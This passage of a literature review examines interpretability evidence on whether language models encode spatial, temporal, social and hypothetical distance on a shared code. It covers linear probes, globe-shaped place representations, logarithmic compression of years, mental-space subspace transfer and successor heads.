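| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
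| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network of 256 units never improved R-squared by more than 0.02. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the scores.

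The last column of the table reports a test of whether the geography comes from the model or from the probe's training labels. A probe could score well even if the model stored only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. It could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, learned from the training labels, and so put every place at the centre of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested it on the missing country. They did the same with states, boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

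Leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data more than doubled the error for places worldwide, but the error stayed well below chance. The probe usually placed the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned geography itself, and they concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cut across national borders could produce the same result. Leaving out a whole period barely increased the error for dates. For New York City, the error on held-out boroughs was close to what guessing would produce.

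They also held out whole categories of names from training, to check that a latitude probe wasn't combining separate directions for cities and lakes. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the error for places worldwide rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, and the error for historical figures didn't change. The main exception was songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation for these works remained high, so the probe had the order mostly right, but its dates were off by a constant, probably because the different kinds of work have different typical dates.

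Gurnee and Tegmark do not report testing a space probe on dates or a date probe on places. Such a test would have been hard to interpret, because there is no reason for north or east to correspond to later dates. Space and time share a natural "far" end only when both are measured from a reference point. Gurnee and Tegmark's results are therefore compatible with a common code for distance but do not support one.

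### Neurons for space and time

A probe is something the researcher adds, so Gurnee and Tegmark also searched the model itself for neurons that do a similar job. A neuron is a unit within a layer that computes a weighted sum of the hidden state and writes its result back. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found some that tracked location or date across every kind of name in the datasets. One of these, in the 7-billion-parameter model, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When the researchers set this neuron to different values while the model completed a sentence about when a famous work was written, the model's prediction of the decade changed.

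These neurons may not be dedicated to coordinates. When the researchers switched off one of the space neurons, the ten predictions that worsened most were all in descriptions of climate, such as the average temperature in January. Latitude and climate are closely related, so a neuron that tracks one will also appear to track the other. Switching off a second space neuron worsened predictions most in sentences about Europe.

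### From an atlas to a globe

Latitude and longitude are coordinates on a flat map with an edge in the Pacific, so the neighbours Fiji and Samoa are about 350 degrees of longitude apart. *There is a globe in your LLM* (jacob_drori, 2024), a short LessWrong post, instead fitted probes for places' three-dimensional coordinates on a globe. It used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gurnee and Tegmark's places, excluding about 7,000 that the model couldn't match to a country. On held-out places, the average error was 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

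These are still coordinates, but they have a useful property that the post doesn't mention. Take a globe of radius 1, with a place at **p** and a reference city at **r**. The squared straight-line distance between them is

$$\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{r}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{p}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{r}\|^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{p} = 2 - 2\,\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

because every point on the surface is at distance 1 from the centre. The right-hand side is a constant plus a weighted sum of the place's three coordinates. If a model encodes those coordinates linearly, then for any city there is already a direction in its hidden states that puts all other places in order of distance from that city. A straight line of years, by contrast, can hide distance from a linear probe. A successful linear probe for "distance from London" would therefore be weak evidence that the model has a code for distance as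 such, because a globe is enough. With an average error of 535 miles, though, the order would be reliable between continents and poor between nearby towns.

One commenter on the post, gabrielrecc, suspected that very simple models would produce much the same map, because the names of nearby places tend to occur together in text. A mathematical theory now explains how this would work for both places and dates.

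### Distances between years

*The Other Mind* is one of the few studies to measure distance directly. It asked 12 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gave a million ratings per model, and the study defined distance as one minus the rating. As a control, it repeated the task with the word "number" in place of "year".

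They then tested how well three formulas predicted these distances:

- The log-linear distance is the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, |log *i* − log *j*|.
- The Levenshtein distance counts how many digits one has to change to turn one year into the other, so 1999 and 2000 are four apart.
- The reference-log-linear distance first measures how far each year is from a reference year *R*, then takes logarithms. If both years are on the same side of *R*, it subtracts one logarithm from the other, and if they are on opposite sides, it adds them.

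The third formula is based on the Weber-Fechner law in the psychology of perception, under which equal ratios, rather than equal differences, feel like equal steps. With the reference year *R* set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is log 20 − log 10, or about 0.69. The distance between 1615 and 1625 is only about 0.02, so two years a decade apart are much more alike if they are long ago. The formula works poorly very close to the reference year. For example, 2024 and 2026 are both one year from 2025, so both give log 1, which is zero, and they come out as identical.

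The results give mixed support to the paper's conclusion that larger models adopt a reference point near the present and compress time logarithmically on either side of it. The reference formula was the best predictor of year ratings in six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o (R-squared 0.54) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.58). Each of the other two formulas was best in two models, and no formula predicted the ratings in the two smallest Llamas. In seven of the other ten models, the reference formula fitted the control ratings of plain numbers, which have no present moment, better than it fitted the ratings of years. But the formulas ranked differently for numbers, with the log-linear formula best in nine of the 12 models.

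That result for numbers isn't good evidence of compression either. Between 1525 and 2524, a number and its logarithm have a correlation of about 0.998, so a model that used plain differences would fit the log-linear formula almost as well, and plain difference was not among the candidates.

The researchers set the reference year at 2025 rather than fitting it to the data, because a model's ratings mix time with other properties of the numerals, which would make a fitted year hard to interpret. They separately checked which stretch of years each model distinguished most sharply. The result was fairly clear for five models and ranged from 2010 to 2024. This supports a reference point in the recent past, but there is a simpler explanation than a sense of "now": text describes recent years in the most detail, so a model has more information to distinguish them. In three separate embedding models,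 which turn text into vectors for search and comparison, distant years were similarly bunched together, and future years were especially alike. The reference formula was the best fit to the distances between years in two of these three.

The researchers fitted linear probes for the three distances at the last prompt token in each of the ten open models. In the Qwen models, the log-linear distance became readable in early layers and the reference distance in middle layers, after which the log-linear distance became much less readable. In the two larger Llamas, the reference distance became as readable as the log-linear one in the final layers, and both remained readable. The paper describes this as a progression from numerals to time. But the model states its rating right after that token, so the late layers must encode the rating, and any formula that predicts the rating will be partly readable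 there.

The study also looked at neurons that respond more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". These make up 0.67 to 1.71 percent of neurons of their type and are concentrated in the middle and late layers. In several models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons dipped near a particular year and rose for years further into the past or future. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the logarithm of the distance from 2025 predicted their activity for past years with an R-squared of 0.756. Neurons that tracked only the calendar year could not produce this rise in both directions, which depends on distance from a reference year.

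### Testing which shape fits

A linear probe looks for a straight axis, but some quantities are circular. December is next to January, and no straight line can put it there while keeping the other months in order. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare such shapes. The researcher first proposes a shape by writing down how far apart any two items would be on it. For dates, let *y* run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. On a line, the distance between two dates is simply |*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|. On a circle it is

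$$d(y_i,y_j) = 2\sin\big(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta)\big), \qquad \delta = |y_i-y_j|$$

which is zero between the first and last days of the year and greatest for dates six months apart. The method then looks for a linear projection *W* of the hidden states, here into three dimensions, that reproduces these distances as closely as possible. It scores the result on held-out items by a quantity called stress:

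$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|W x_i - W x_j\| - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

Here *x* is an item's hidden state and *d* is the proposed distance. The shape with the lowest stress fits best.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote short prompts in which three people each did something at a stated time, followed by a question such as who did it first. They tested three small models from different families and two larger Llamas. A circle fitted calendar dates best in nearly every model. When the question was who was born in a particular season, the same dates formed separate clusters by the end of the prompt, so the shape depends partly on the task.

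For durations and frequencies, which are both magnitudes, a line with logarithmic spacing fit best. On such a line, the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a month to several months. This agrees with Cacioli's RSA results for durations. However, Tiblias and colleagues warn that the pattern may come from their own labels, which were spaced logarithmically. A model that merely places a day, a week, a month and a year in order at equal intervals will look like one that spaces them logarithmically.

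Stress scores for different shapes were often very close, and the researchers had to resample the data 500 times to separate them. A low score doesn't rule out other shapes, because the method shows only that some projection of the hidden states has the proposed form. The same hidden states could contain a circle in one subspace and a line in another. However, randomly shuffled labels gave high stress, so the method doesn't produce a good fit for arbitrary labels.

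One experiment covered a magnitude (duration) and a coordinate (date) together. Each prompt gave an event's starting date and duration, and the projection put the two on separate axes. The researchers had proposed a flat plane with one axis for each quantity, and the method looked for a projection of that form, so the result is not evidence that the model keeps the two separate.

When the method was applied to cities, a sphere fitted better than the alternatives in all three models. The sphere scored 2.14 to 2.29 and the next best shape scored 1.98 to 2.12, measured as −log *S*, where higher is better. This agrees well with the globe reported in the LessWrong post.

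### Relative position in described scenes

The results so far involve facts the model recalls from training. A model can also work out where things are from a description of a scene, and two studies that probed for this got very different scores.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. Linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the relation almost perfectly at every layer tested. The relation is a label rather than a coordinate, magnitude or distance, and the study explicitly excludes distances. The score is also less impressive than it looks, because each sentence names the relation and the probe may only be detecting that word.

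Tehenan and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the three dimensions in which the spatial relations varied most. At layer 24, the deepest they examined, opposite relations pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the direction for "above and right" nearly matched the sum of "above" and "right" (a cosine of 0.99). In the full space, that cosine was only 0.39, and "in front" and "behind" were nearly unrelated rather than opposite, so the regular geometry takes up a small part of the hidden state. Adding one of these directions to the hidden state made the model name the corresponding relation in 74 percent of trials overall, ranging from 100 percent for "above" to 5 percent for "behind". Success meant producing the right word, so a direction that only made that word more likely would have worked as well.

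*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder problem, in which descriptions linked several objects in a chain and the model had to work out the relation between two that no sentence compared directly. The probes predicted the displacement (distance and direction) from one object to the other. In a second task, the model read a series of moves and had to give the final coordinates, and in a third, it read a series of turns and had to give the final heading. The table shows the best R-squared for the English versions and the layer where it occurred.

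| What the probe predicts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement between two objects | 0.37 (layer 19) | 0.38 (layer 25) |
| Coordinates after a series of moves | 0.40 (layer 20) | 0.39 (layer 26) |
| Heading after a series of turns | about 0 | about 0 |

The paper's scores for coordinates after moves are inconsistent, since its text also gives a peak of about 0.25 near layer 16 for the same Qwen model. Either way, the scores are well below those for famous places, and they fell sharply in the final layers. The contrast with Tehenan and colleagues probably reflects the difference between reading one relation from a sentence and combining several. The models were only moderately good at the tasks, and Qwen answered 49 percent of the English displacement questions correctly.

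Llama answered only 4 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, far below chance, which suggests that it failed to follow the answer format. Yet a probe trained on its hidden states did at least as well as one trained on Qwen's. There is some evidence that this information affects Qwen's answers. When An and colleagues replaced Qwen's hidden states with ones from a scene with different positions, its answers shifted towards those positions, most strongly when the replacement was made at layers 14 to 18.

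The most relevant result for a common code comes from An and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find the features selective for space in each task. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Only 12 to 18 percent of the space-selective features overlapped between tasks. If position and heading share so few features, one should not assume that either shares a code with time. However, low overlap isn't conclusive, because sparse autoencoders can split a single direction into several features.

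### Why months form a circle and years form a curve

Many different models represent months as a circle, years as a curve and places as a map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that these shapes can arise from how often words appear near each other alone. The paper's proofs apply to word embeddings, where the link between text and vectors is simple enough to calculate.

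Let *P*ᵢ be how often word *i* occurs and *P*ᵢⱼ how often words *i* and *j* occur close together. Training a word embedding gives vectors whose dot products approximate a table *M* of these statistics:

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}_j \approx M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

An entry of *M* is positive if two words occur together more often than expected by chance, zero if exactly as often, and negative if less often. The principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the words vary most, come from the eigenvectors of *M*. An eigenvector is a pattern of values that multiplication by *M* only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.

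The main assumption is that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August, or as November and January. Number the months 0 to 11 and write *C*(*d*) for the entry at an interval of *d* months. Now multiply *M* by a wave that completes *k* cycles in a year:

$$\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+d)}{12} = \left[\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}$$

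This holds because *C* is the same for *d* months ahead and *d* months behind, so the sine terms in the expansion cancel. The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in square brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector and that number is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with the same number of cycles has the same eigenvalue.

A word's coordinate along each principal component is its value in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue. For the wave with one cycle a year, month *i* therefore has coordinates proportional to

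$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

and these are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle. Faster waves are present as well, but they are weaker if months occur together less and less often as the interval between them grows. In real text the fall is roughly exponential. The circle therefore dominates, and the faster waves add ripples to it in other dimensions.

Years don't wrap around, so the calculation must change at the ends of the range. Karkada and colleagues show that, with an exponential fall, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, but their frequencies don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The first component is a sine that rises through most of the range. The second is a cosine that peaks in the middle and falls towards both ends. Plotting one against the other puts the years in order along a smooth, open curve. The same reasoning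 extends to places in two dimensions, although real places are unevenly spaced and the waves are only approximate. For the 48 contiguous US states, the predicted patterns broadly matched those in word embeddings and inside a large language model.

The theory also explains why linear probes work so well on a curved representation. A probe can add up the waves to recover the year or the latitude, and each extra component makes the estimate more accurate. For a quantity in *D* dimensions, the squared error with *r* components falls in proportion to *r*^(−1/*D*). This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that a few dozen components put places and dates in roughly the right order, but exact values required many more.

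The second component for years depends only on how far a year is from the middle of the range, so a linear probe can use a smooth curve of this kind to predict a year's distance from the middle. If a probe for "distance from 1950" works on years from 1900 to 2000, the curve alone could explain its success, even if the model has no special code for distance.

### Deleting the months' links to each other

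It would be natural to assume that the circle depends on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues tested this on a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words from English Wikipedia. The paper's abstract speaks of removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the experiment in its main text deleted the month-by-month entries from the table and left everything else in place. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them closely matched the statistics that the researchers had deleted. (The analysis left out May, which is also a common verb.)

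The information about the order of the months came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so such words indirectly reflect how far apart the months are. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

To explain this, the paper assumes that each seasonal word is most common at a particular time of year. Averaged over the year, how often two such words occur together then depends only on the gap between their peaks, so the whole seasonal vocabulary has the same symmetry as the months. The eigenvalues of its waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months' links to each other changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large the vocabulary, so it has little effect on the strongest waves. The embedding must have far fewer dimensions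 than there are words, because with enough dimensions it would reproduce every entry, including the deletions.

This makes gabrielrecc's suspicion look right, at least for the basic geometry, and makes that geometry weaker evidence for a common code. Places and dates can each have a smooth, ordered code simply because text mentions nearby places together and nearby dates together. One would expect the same geometry if the two domains had separate axes of the same shape.

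The equation for dot products also implies a condition for a shared axis, which Karkada and colleagues don't discuss. If a place and a date occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, their entry in *M* is zero and their vectors are at right angles. For the two domains to share an axis in a word embedding, far places would have to occur with remote dates, and near places with recent ones, more often than chance, either directly or through words such as "distant" that occur with both. Unlike a word embedding, a large language model could compute a common quantity from two separate codes in its layers, but the shapes that probes and scaling methods have found so far don't require that computation.

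## What is known about social and hypothetical distance

No published study appears to have trained a probe for social distance on a language model and then tested it on space or time, or the reverse. The idea that models encode friends and strangers along the same directions as near and far places therefore rests on an analogy with people, mainly on Parkinson and colleagues' brain scans of 15 adults. There seems to be no evidence against the idea either.

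The gap matters most for the broadest claim, that one code covers all four kinds of psychological distance, and much less for the narrower claim that one code covers space, time and number.

Some work on language models applies construal level theory to the distance a user feels rather than to distance represented in the model. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), for example, suggests that a fast, confident answer could make a task seem closer in time, but calls this explanation untested.

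### Family trees

The nearest evidence from hidden states is about kinship. Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, asked language models questions such as whether one member of the Kennedy family was an ancestor of another, and saved the hidden state on the last token of the first person's name. The first principal component of these hidden states often encoded gender, and the next few carried some information about generation. This is weaker evidence than a fitted probe with a held-out score.

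Generation is also a position in the family tree rather than a distance between people. A person's grandmother and grandson are equally far from them but in opposite directions, while a sister and a third cousin belong to the same generation even though the sister is a closer relative. In famous families, generation tracks date of birth, which probes recover well for historical figures. A probe for generation might therefore transfer to dates for reasons unrelated to social distance.

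Made-up families avoid the problem with dates. Baek and colleagues also used one, describing its family tree in the prompt. They compared Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states with the embeddings that small networks learn when trained only on the family tree. For both the Kennedys and the made-up family, the hidden states matched the learned embeddings better than they matched random ones.

The small networks also give a reason to doubt that kinship fits on one scale. When Baek and colleagues trained them only to predict who descends from whom, the networks placed people on a plane so that each person's descendants fell inside a cone. With suitable axes, one person descends from another only if the first lies farther along both axes than the second. Of the 123 networks that learned the Kennedy family tree perfectly, 57 fitted this rule almost without error. A single axis would put every pair of people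 in order, even cousins, neither of whom descends from the other.

In *Le sens de la famille*, Tanguy, Fabre and colleagues (2024) studied French kinship terms in word embeddings built from five collections of text. The distances between the terms correlated with distances computed from features such as gender and ancestry. These aren't social distances, since "brother" and "sister" differ in gender but a brother is no more socially distant than a sister.

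A newer method might help separate how closely two entities are linked from what links them. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) fits a projection of the hidden states in which the distance between two entities reflects whether they are related, and the direction from one to the other reflects the type of relation. In Llama3-8B, the probe decoded both in five domains, best around layers 12 to 15. A test of social distance would use only the part of such a probe that measures how far apart two people are.

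### A score for social closeness

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured social closeness in text with a score read from a model's output probabilities, not from its hidden states. Their main subject was human-like tone in chatbots, and the closeness score belongs to a set of social scores that they call SocioT. For a text *s*, it is

$$T(s) = \log\frac{P_{\text{close}}(s)}{P_{\text{stranger}}(s)}$$

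The numerator comes from the probability that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, assigns to the text when it is preceded by "My friend said", or by the same phrase with "partner", "girlfriend", "boyfriend", "husband" or "wife" in place of "friend". The denominator comes from the probability when the text is preceded by "The stranger said". Both use only the first 300 characters of the text. "Thank you for sharing that" gets a positive score, which indicates social closeness, while a sentence explaining that the capybara is an animal of the Americas gets a negative one.

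To check the score, four students judged 120 texts as close or distant. They agreed well (Fleiss' kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The texts they judged close had higher scores on average.

But the closeness score measures who would be likely to say a text, not how close the people in it are to each other. "David has 2 brothers" also scores as close. Texts with personal pronouns and social words tend to score high, and texts with long words and analytical language tend to score low. In chatbot outputs, the score correlated at 0.87 with human-like tone, which Cheng and colleagues measured by comparing "he said" and "she said" with "it said". The score may therefore mostly separate conversation from exposition.

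Output probabilities also can't show which directions in the hidden states carry closeness, or whether any single direction does. A different version of the score would come nearer to a probe. If *h* is the final hidden state after normalisation, a model's relative preference between two next words *a* and *b* is

$$\log\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = (u_a - u_b)\cdot h$$

where *u*ₐ and *u*_b are the words' output weights. Suppose the text came first, followed by "said the", and the researcher compared "friend" with "stranger" as the next word. The score would then be a linear function of one hidden state, and its direction could be tried on places and dates. Since that direction would be tied to the words "friend" and "stranger", a positive result would still need controls for wording.

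### Closeness, status and kinship

Training a probe for social distance requires distance labels, but social distance has no standard unit like the kilometre or the second. Kinship looks the most promising source of labels because one can count the links between two relatives, although different ways of counting can rank relatives differently.

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) tests kinship reasoning with 500 small family graphs whose basic links are parenthood, siblinghood and marriage. In one graph, Julia and Ben are siblings and Ben is Eric's parent, so Julia is Eric's aunt. She is two links from Eric, the same distance as a grandparent. If only parent-child links count, she is three links away and a grandparent is still two. The benchmark treats its 15 relations as categories, so it doesn't need to choose between these counts. Neither count measures social closeness, such as whether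 Eric prefers a friend's company to a relative's.

Closeness labels can also pick up status by accident. Korean verb endings, for example, mark the relationship between speaker and hearer, but they reflect both status and closeness. According to *Building Korean linguistic resource for NLU data generation* (2026), the four formal styles depend on social position and the two informal ones on intimacy. *LoCar* (2026) describes the most formal of the common styles as suitable both for strangers meeting for the first time and for showing high respect. A probe trained on these endings could therefore fail to distinguish a stranger from a revered teacher.

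The same problem affects Cheng and colleagues' scores in English. Human-like tone correlated at 0.87 with closeness and at −0.80 with status. If both figures come from the same texts, closeness and status must themselves have a negative correlation of at least 0.40 in size, because

$$r_{cs} \le r_{ct}\,r_{st} + \sqrt{(1-r_{ct}^2)(1-r_{st}^2)} = -0.70 + 0.30 = -0.40$$

Here *c* is closeness, *s* is status and *t* is tone. A probe trained on the closeness scores could therefore do fairly well by detecting low status.

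Closeness between people can mean several things. *Quantifying Intimacy in Language* (2020) distinguishes intimate interactions from intimate relationships, since people who aren't close can still have an intimate conversation. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) place relationships on a scale from formal to intimate, which they distinguish from how often people meet and how much they care about each other's welfare. For example, coworkers may meet every day and want each other to succeed but still be quite formal.

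Chen and colleagues' theory is about how people interpret behaviour, and they used language models only to propose and score possible actions. It does offer a way to put numbers on intimacy, by asking how uncomfortable an action such as sharing a burrito would be:

$$\text{discomfort}(a \mid I) = \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

Here *I* is the intimacy of the relationship, risk(*a*) is how far the action exposes people to each other, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. An intimacy of 0.5 with γ = 2 and an intimacy of 0.75 with γ = 1 both leave a quarter of the discomfort, so the same behaviour fits different intimacy values unless the researcher fixes γ first. The order of relationships by intimacy doesn't depend on γ, which is a good reason to score social probes by rank.

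Rank correlation doesn't help if the labels put people in the wrong order, though. It seems safer to label each pair of people separately for closeness, status, kinship and liking, and to test whether a transferred probe still follows closeness when the other three are held constant.

### One switch for many contexts

The evidence about hypothetical distance is better. It comes from work on mental spaces, the linguist Gilles Fauconnier's term for the partial worlds that language sets up alongside reality. For example, a flower can be red in reality and purple in a portrait. Space builders are the expressions that set up these worlds, such as "in the painting", "Alice believes", "yesterday" or "if things were different". Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats belief, tense and possibility as separate phenomena, but Fauconnier treated them as the same operation.

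Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested which description fits language models in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They wrote short texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in some other context, and ended each text with a neutral mention of the object. They used nine kinds of context: painting, film, dream, belief, reported speech, the past, yesterday, hypothetical and possibility. On Qwen2.5-3B, linear probes at the final mention recovered the object's real colour with 0.96 accuracy and its colour in the painting with 0.94, where chance was 0.25.

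The model thus encodes both colours, and something must determine which one it names. Steele and colleagues looked for this with Distributed Alignment Search, a method that learns where to intervene. It takes a target text and a donor text, picks *k* directions in the space of hidden states, and replaces the target's values along those directions with the donor's:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + RR^\top\,(h_{\text{donor}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

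The columns of *R* are the *k* perpendicular directions, and *k* is the rank of the subspace. The swap leaves everything outside the subspace unchanged. Training adjusts *R*, with the model's weights fixed, until the swap makes the model name the colour from the donor's context. The flip rate is the share of held-out texts in which this happens.

The transfer test applied a rank-8 subspace learned on one kind of builder, such as the hypothetical, to other kinds, such as belief and yesterday, without changing it. Random subspaces of the same rank flipped 28 to 38 percent of answers, while the learned subspace flipped 100 percent within the kind of builder used for training, in all three models. The transfer index rescales the flip rates so that 0 is the random rate and 1 is the rate within the training builder.

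| Model | Average transfer index | Lowest of three runs | Highest of three runs | Answers flipped on other builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 81% to 85% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 79% to 84% |

Steele and colleagues decided beforehand that an index of 0.7 would count as one shared mechanism. All three averages passed, but at least one run fell below 0.7 for both Qwen and Falcon3. Subspaces of rank 4 did nearly as well as those of rank 8. A subspace learned on the past also worked on the future, which was not among the builders used for training. Its flip rates were 0.81 to 0.90, compared with 0.27 to 0.33 for random subspaces. Subspaces learned on painting were the exception, transferring less well.

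Steele and colleagues also tested whether the swap simply carries the donor's colour across, a concern on Qwen because the intervention was at layer 34 of 36, close to the output. They used a painting donor with a colour that didn't appear in the target. The model mostly switched to the target's own painted colour and named the donor's colour at most 13 percent of the time, which suggests that the subspace selects a context. They report this control for paintings, so it is less certain that the same holds for every transfer between builders.

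Simpler methods would not have detected the shared subspace. On Qwen and Pythia, the directions from the average hidden state for reality to the average for each other context typically had cosines of only about 0.3 with one another. Pushing Qwen's hidden states along such a direction worked no better than pushing them along a random one. This is an actual example of the problem with comparing angles, because the directions share a subspace despite their low cosines.

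The subspace also doesn't control everything the model does with a colour. In one task, Qwen had to apply a rule that blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown ones go to Ben. Intervening on a subspace learned on the reported colour changed the colour Qwen reported every time, but never changed the recipient. In Falcon3, the recipient changed about half the time.

### Why a switch is not a scale

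Steele and colleagues' result is good evidence that small models share some machinery between contexts that differ from reality, but not that they share a scale of distance, because the texts don't vary how far a context is from reality. A cup has one colour in reality and another yesterday, but the study never compares yesterday with a century ago, or something likely with something barely possible. A mechanism that only distinguished "real" from "other" would produce the same flip rates.

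The method also doesn't test whether two domains order their items the same way. A swap copies the donor's values along the subspace, so it can succeed even if remote times lie at one end of an axis and unlikely events at the other. Subspace transfer shows that two domains use the same dimensions. Probe transfer is a stricter test because the probe must also put the items in the right order. The success with past and future therefore doesn't show whether the model encodes distance from now or a signed position in time.

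Nested contexts offer some evidence against a scale of remoteness. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and in OLMo-2-7B, the subspaces that selected "Alice believes" and "Alice used to believe" were nearly at right angles, and neither subspace worked for the other context. On a single scale, "Alice used to believe" should lie further along the same direction as "Alice believes", because it is two steps from present reality rather than one. But Steele and colleagues caution that their training isolates whatever distinguishes the two contexts, so it could have removed a component they share.

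The models had difficulty with nested possibility, the construction closest to hypothetical distance. When told that someone believes a cup is red and might believe it is blue, they often answered "red" when asked what color the person might believe it is. They assigned the correct answer between 4 and 62 percent of the probability.

A proper test would need several degrees of distance within each context. Researchers could fit a probe to the order of "yesterday", "last year" and "a century ago", then apply it to events described as likely, doubtful and almost impossible. They could also apply it to text about partners, acquaintances and strangers, which Steele and colleagues' texts don't cover. Their belief sentences name another person but don't vary how close that person is to anyone.

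## The view that one magnitude code serves many domains

A language model has to learn a huge number of tasks with a fixed number of weights. People who expect a shared code argue that it therefore gains by learning order and amount once and reusing them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argues that having limited parameters makes it useful to reuse them across distinct but related tasks. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) apply the same idea to ordered lists in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*. "One" and "January" both correspond to the number 1, so a model could use the same components to continue a list of number words and a list of months.

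The argument for a shared code is fairly weak for storage. A separate axis for each domain uses only one direction in a hidden state with thousands of dimensions, and it lets a token carry two values at once. Text about an ancient temple round the corner involves both "long ago" and "nearby", and on a single axis the two values would add up and become impossible to separate. The argument is stronger for calculation, because the model has to learn a rule for adding or comparing from examples, and examples from every domain can help it learn a shared rule. So a model might well store each domain separately and convert the values to a common code only when it has to calculate.

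### Heads that move to the next item

Early evidence of reuse came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn an item in an ordered list into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They tested each head on eight kinds of sequence: numerals up to 200, number words, words such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the items, its output scored the correct next item above everything else in the sequence. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

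For one head to handle so many sequences, the items need something in common. Gould and colleagues proposed that the representation of item *i* in sequence *s* is a sum of two parts,

$$h_{i,s} = v_i + v_s$$

where the first part carries the position and the second identifies the sequence. "February" would be "second" plus "month". On Pythia-1.4B, they learned a linear map that extracts the position part, then combined the position of one item with the sequence part of another. The result decoded to the right item for every held-out pair. It also worked for Roman numerals up to XII, which were not in the training data, except for I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters. The successor head itself didn't always turn these recombined representations into the correct next item, so the separation isn't perfectly clean.

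They also trained a linear probe to predict the last digit, using only numerals, and tested it on the other seven kinds of sequence. It was right on 94 of 102 items, where guessing would get about 10. Since "February" and "2" have no characters in common, shared spelling can't explain this.

Interventions were less successful. Replacing the feature for 5 with the feature for 7 in the representation of "fifth" made the head favour "eighth", as it should. When the new digit was larger than the old one, the method worked 89 percent of the time for the numbers 20 to 29 but only 53 percent for months, and it failed for days and letters. It also tended to fail when the new digit was smaller. The head generally favours later items over earlier ones, and the last-digit features don't account for this bias.

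### Shared circuits for continuing a list

Lan and colleagues looked for the circuit, or full set of components, that a model needs to continue a list. They gave GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, prompts that listed three people born in February, March and April and stopped just before a fourth person's birth month. Other versions used numerals and number words. They measured performance as the gap between the model's score for the correct next item and its score for repeating the last one. They then ablated one component at a time by replacing its output with its average output on scrambled sequences, and kept the component if performance without it fell below 80 percent of the original.

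The three circuits shared several heads. The table shows how much performance drops when one of these heads is removed, along with results from the larger Llama-2-7B.

| Model and head | Apparent role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 4.4 | detects items that are in order | −33% | −34% | −73% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7.11 | passes this information to the last token | −42% | −45% | −45% |
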